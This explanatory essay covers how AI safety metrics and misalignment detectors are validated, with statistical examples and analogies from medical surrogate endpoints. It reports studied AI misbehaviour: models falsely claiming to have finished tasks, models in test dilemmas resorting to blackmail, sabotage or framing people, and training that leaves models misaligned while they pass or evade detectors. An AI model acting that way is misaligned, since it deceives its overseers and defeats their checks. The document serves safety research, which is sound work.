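Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for six categories of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 across all misalignment categories, so they probably calculated the two figures differently. But the forecasts for the six were also significantly worse under the registered scoring rule. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, so these conversations resemble little of what a coding agent does.

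Outsiders also lack access to the models' private reasoning, which helps a grader judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error for misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll then applied the method to 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two methods' rankings of those models had a correlation of 0.97. They caution that both methods may mainly reflect general quality, such as following instructions and avoiding made-up facts. They could compare WildChat with real use only for OpenAI's models, so WildChat's accuracy for other companies' models is unknown until those companies run the same check on their records.

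## From a validated metric to a decision about new runs

After testing its metrics on old runs, a laboratory must decide which metrics to test on new ones. The old runs serve as a screening test, which needs few resources and shortens the list for a second stage that needs many more. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) describes the same arrangement in hiring and drug discovery, where employers and researchers use a computer's predictions to choose a few candidates for closer study.

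### Twenty candidates, two of them useful

Suppose a laboratory has twenty candidate metrics and two are useful, but nobody knows which. Its archive test passes 80% of useful metrics and 5% of useless ones. On average, 1.6 of the two useful metrics pass, along with 0.9 of the eighteen useless ones. The laboratory therefore takes an average of 2.5 metrics to new runs, of which 64% are useful.

Flexible analysis makes the screen much weaker. If researchers give each metric ten independent tries, about 40% of useless ones will pass, as calculated earlier. Then 8.8 metrics go forward on average, and only 18% of them are useful. The table ignores the extra useful metrics that would also pass. Treating runs from the same base model as independent can weaken the screen as much, since a useless metric then passes about half the time under the earlier assumptions.

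The table assumes that each metric needs twenty new runs of its own.

| | No screen | Strict screen | Screen with flexible analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics taken to new runs | 20 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Share of these that are useful | 10% | 64% | 18% |
| Useful metrics lost | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| New runs needed | 400 | 50 | 176 |
| New runs per useful metric tested | 200 | 31 | 110 |

The strict screen has a 36% chance of rejecting at least one of the two useful metrics. The laboratory would probably never find out, because it doesn't test rejected metrics again.

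### When a weak screen is worth using

Even the weak screen saves 224 of the 400 runs. It rejects 0.4 useful metrics on average, so it is worth using if a useful metric is worth less than 560 runs (224/0.4) to the laboratory. The case for screening is stronger if the budget is fixed. With 100 new runs, the laboratory can test five metrics. Choosing them from those that passed the weak screen, rather than at random, raises the average number of useful ones from 0.5 to about 0.9.

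These savings mostly disappear if the metrics can share runs. A metric that only makes forecasts doesn't need its own runs, so the laboratory can compute all twenty on the same new models and apply a stricter significance threshold. With a Bonferroni correction, an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 requires about 53 independent runs for twenty metrics, 47 for nine and 38 for three. The strict screen would therefore save only about fifteen runs, and the weak one about six. It is probably better to skip the screen and test all twenty on new runs, especially if the laboratory is going to train those models anyway. A metric does need its own runs when testing it means changing the training, as when Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose new orderings of problems.

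A direct test is also better when the archive is too small to identify useful metrics reliably. With nine effective runs, a metric with a true correlation of 0.5 would pass at the 5% level about a quarter of the time, so the screen would reject about 1.5 of the two useful metrics on average. If the p-value threshold were raised to 0.40, about 70% of such metrics would pass, along with 40% of useless ones. That is slightly worse than the screen with flexible analysis, but the laboratory would know the error rate and could plan for the extra tests.

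Metrics that pass will usually look better than they are. *Study Designs and Statistical Analyses for Biomarker Research* (Gosho, Nagashima and Sato, 2012) notes that highly cited studies of medical markers often overestimate their findings, and that many of these studies were small and among the first on their subject. On nine effective runs, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be significant, so a metric with a true correlation of 0.5 can pass only if chance raises the measured correlation. A laboratory that took the 0.67 at face value would plan about 15 new runs for the prospective test when it needed about 29, and would miss the real relation about half the time.

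### Discarding failed models or training until they pass

So far, we have only used the metric to predict outcomes. But laboratories want metrics they can act on, and acting on a metric can make it stop predicting those outcomes.

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott (2025) illustrates this with a test of whether a model is aligned, meaning that it has the goals its developers intended. Suppose 90% of training ideas produce misaligned models, and the test is right about 90% of models of either kind. Out of 100 models, nine of the ten aligned ones pass, and so do nine of the ninety misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

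If the laboratory discards each model that fails and trains another using a random idea from its list, the 50% still holds, because the model it keeps is a random draw from those that pass. Since 18% of models pass, the laboratory must train between five and six on average to get one that passes.

The laboratory could instead penalise the model during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a tiny change to a misaligned model's weights can turn a fail into a pass. Training would then probably make that change and leave the model misaligned. Nearly every model would pass, and the chance of alignment would stay at about 10%. He acknowledges that this does not follow strictly from the assumptions, because it depends on the path training takes.

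His analogy is a search for someone who speaks French. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence and gives a million pounds to the first who can. Bob uses the same sentence, but first puts up a poster announcing it and the prize. People who don't speak French look up the translation, so Bob's winner is no more likely than anyone else to speak French.

MacDermott considers the objection that aligned models may be rarer and tests worse than in his example. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. He accepts this. His argument was against the view that a laboratory that detects misalignment can only stop development or train against the detector. He adds that several decent, independent detectors could together be as good as one very good one. If a model passed seven detectors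 as weak as the one in the objection, and their errors were independent, its chance of being aligned would rise from 1% to about 56%.

A commenter on the post raised a different problem: training ideas may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out, and the chance of alignment is back to 10%. A laboratory that kept discarding models until one passed would end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, the same as if it had discarded none. It should therefore count the failures as evidence about its methods, not only about the discarded models.

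### When training on the metric might be better

A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, argues that keeping a test out of training is not always best. It uses Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models) × odds of alignment before the test

Training on the test can change both terms on the right. It usually makes the test less informative, but it may also raise the share of models that are aligned. In MacDermott's example, suppose training on the test made the test worthless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The laboratory would then do better than the 50% it gets by discarding failures, and would not have to throw any models away. This matters if the laboratory can afford only one or two runs. The reply also suggests using a good test on throwaway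 runs to learn which training ideas are bad, and describes this as better than simply discarding failures.

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with a lie detector could produce either honest models or models that evaded the detector, depending on the detector's accuracy and the training method.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 in two ways that produced similar scores on one test but different results elsewhere. The test used fictional dilemmas that tempted the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of them. The researchers first trained it on scenarios much like those in the test. Examples of the model resisting temptation lowered the rate to 15%, and examples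 that also explained its ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%. With more data, the rate fell to about 1%. But training on such scenarios did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits.

The researchers then tried examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on this dataset matched the best test result with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better on an audit. So a low score on the original test meant different things for the two models. The audit is also only a metric, but it was more informative because the researchers had not trained on scenarios like those in it.

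Much real development falls between discarding models and training directly on a test. *nostalgebraist's shortform* discusses a published description of a developer running the same tests on many snapshots of a model and using the results to guide further training. If developers continue until the model passes most of the tests, the released model is certain to pass them, so a pass is no longer clear evidence of alignment. This is another case of adaptive reuse, but here the researchers adjust the model instead of the metric.

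*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (CoT stands for chain of thought) favours using some metrics in training and keeping others only for evaluation. That works only if the two groups don't share weaknesses. A laboratory could check this by training a small model against one metric and measuring how much worse the others became at detecting the misbehaviour that remained.

### A marker that improved while more patients died

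Medicine has long used surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for outcomes such as survival because they are available sooner. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, warns of a similar substitution in AI, where halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it causes.

A well-known failure involved extra heartbeats after a heart attack. Patients who have them are at higher risk of dying from heart problems (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). Doctors often prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs did save lives, in patients whose extra beats they had already been shown to suppress.

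After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). The extra heartbeats were a real warning sign, but suppressing them with these drugs made patients more likely to die.

The drugs probably affected survival in another way. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, explain that flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, which can cause dangerous rhythms in muscle that is short of blood. They also argue that doctors have applied the result too broadly, since most patients in the trial had a weakly pumping heart and a recent heart attack. Similarly, a safety metric that fails under one training method may still work under another, so researchers need to test it under several.

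### What trial-level validation requires

Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, distinguish two levels of validation. Patient-level validation shows that people with a better marker have better outcomes. Trial-level validation shows that treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* reports that agencies deciding which treatments to fund give trial-level evidence the most weight. Testing a safety metric on past experiments, however, usually resembles patient-level validation.

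A marker can predict individual patients' outcomes very well but be a poor predictor of a treatment's effect on those outcomes. Some breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery have no invasive cancer left by the time of the operation, which is called a complete response. In an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had recurrences, deaths and similar events at 0.44 times the rate of the others. But a treatment's effect on the rate of complete response explained only 3% of the variation between trials in its effect on these events (95% confidence interval 0 to 25%).

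By contrast, survival without a recurrence was a good surrogate for overall survival in trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with high levels of a particular growth protein. The drugs' effects on the surrogate explained 85% of the variation in their effects on overall survival.

Buyse and colleagues give three explanations for such failures, and each could apply to training runs. One is that a treatment may affect the outcome directly, as the heart drugs did. A new training method might likewise lower a deception score while making a model more willing to seek power. Another is that a confounder, such as the severity of a patient's disease or, in the run archive, the base model, can produce the correlation.

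Their third explanation is that people respond to the marker. Doctors may treat patients more aggressively after a poor response, which improves those patients' outcomes and hides differences between the original treatments. Suppose a laboratory's metric correctly identifies ten runs that would misbehave 30% of the time and ten that would misbehave 5% of the time. If extra safety training then lowers the first group's rate to 5%, the metric will not correlate with the final rates, even though its forecasts were right. To keep checking the metric, the laboratory could copy some randomly chosen flagged checkpoints and finish training the copies without the extra safety training. It would evaluate these copies in isolation and never release them.

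Trial-level validation needs a series of randomised comparisons. For each trial, researchers estimate how much the treatment changed the marker and how much it changed the outcome. They then plot the two effects, with one point per trial, and check how well the effect on the marker predicts the effect on the outcome. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival* puts the minimum at ten trials. Its researchers had only two large ones, so they grouped the participating hospitals by region into 28 smaller units. A laboratory could similarly count each base model as a separate trial of the same training method, but this would provide little evidence about how the metric would respond to a new method.

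The sixty-run archive contains some evidence of this kind. Because the laboratory trained every base model on every dataset, the archive can show whether switching to a dataset with a lower score also lowers misbehaviour. No run trained a model to lower its score, so the archive has no evidence about the effect of doing this. Testing ten ways of doing this on all five base models would take fifty new runs, plus untreated runs for comparison.

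Even trial-level validation can go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatment effects on the time before the disease progressed explained 98% of the variation in effects on survival in ten trials from a period when patients had few other treatments. In 22 more recent trials, they explained 46%. Buyse and colleagues suggest that active treatments given after progression can weaken the link.

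American drug regulators handle this uncertainty in stages. They accept complete response in breast cancer as grounds for early approval, but require evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. A laboratory could likewise use a promising metric to decide which runs to examine first, but still measure misbehaviour directly in every model it plans to release.
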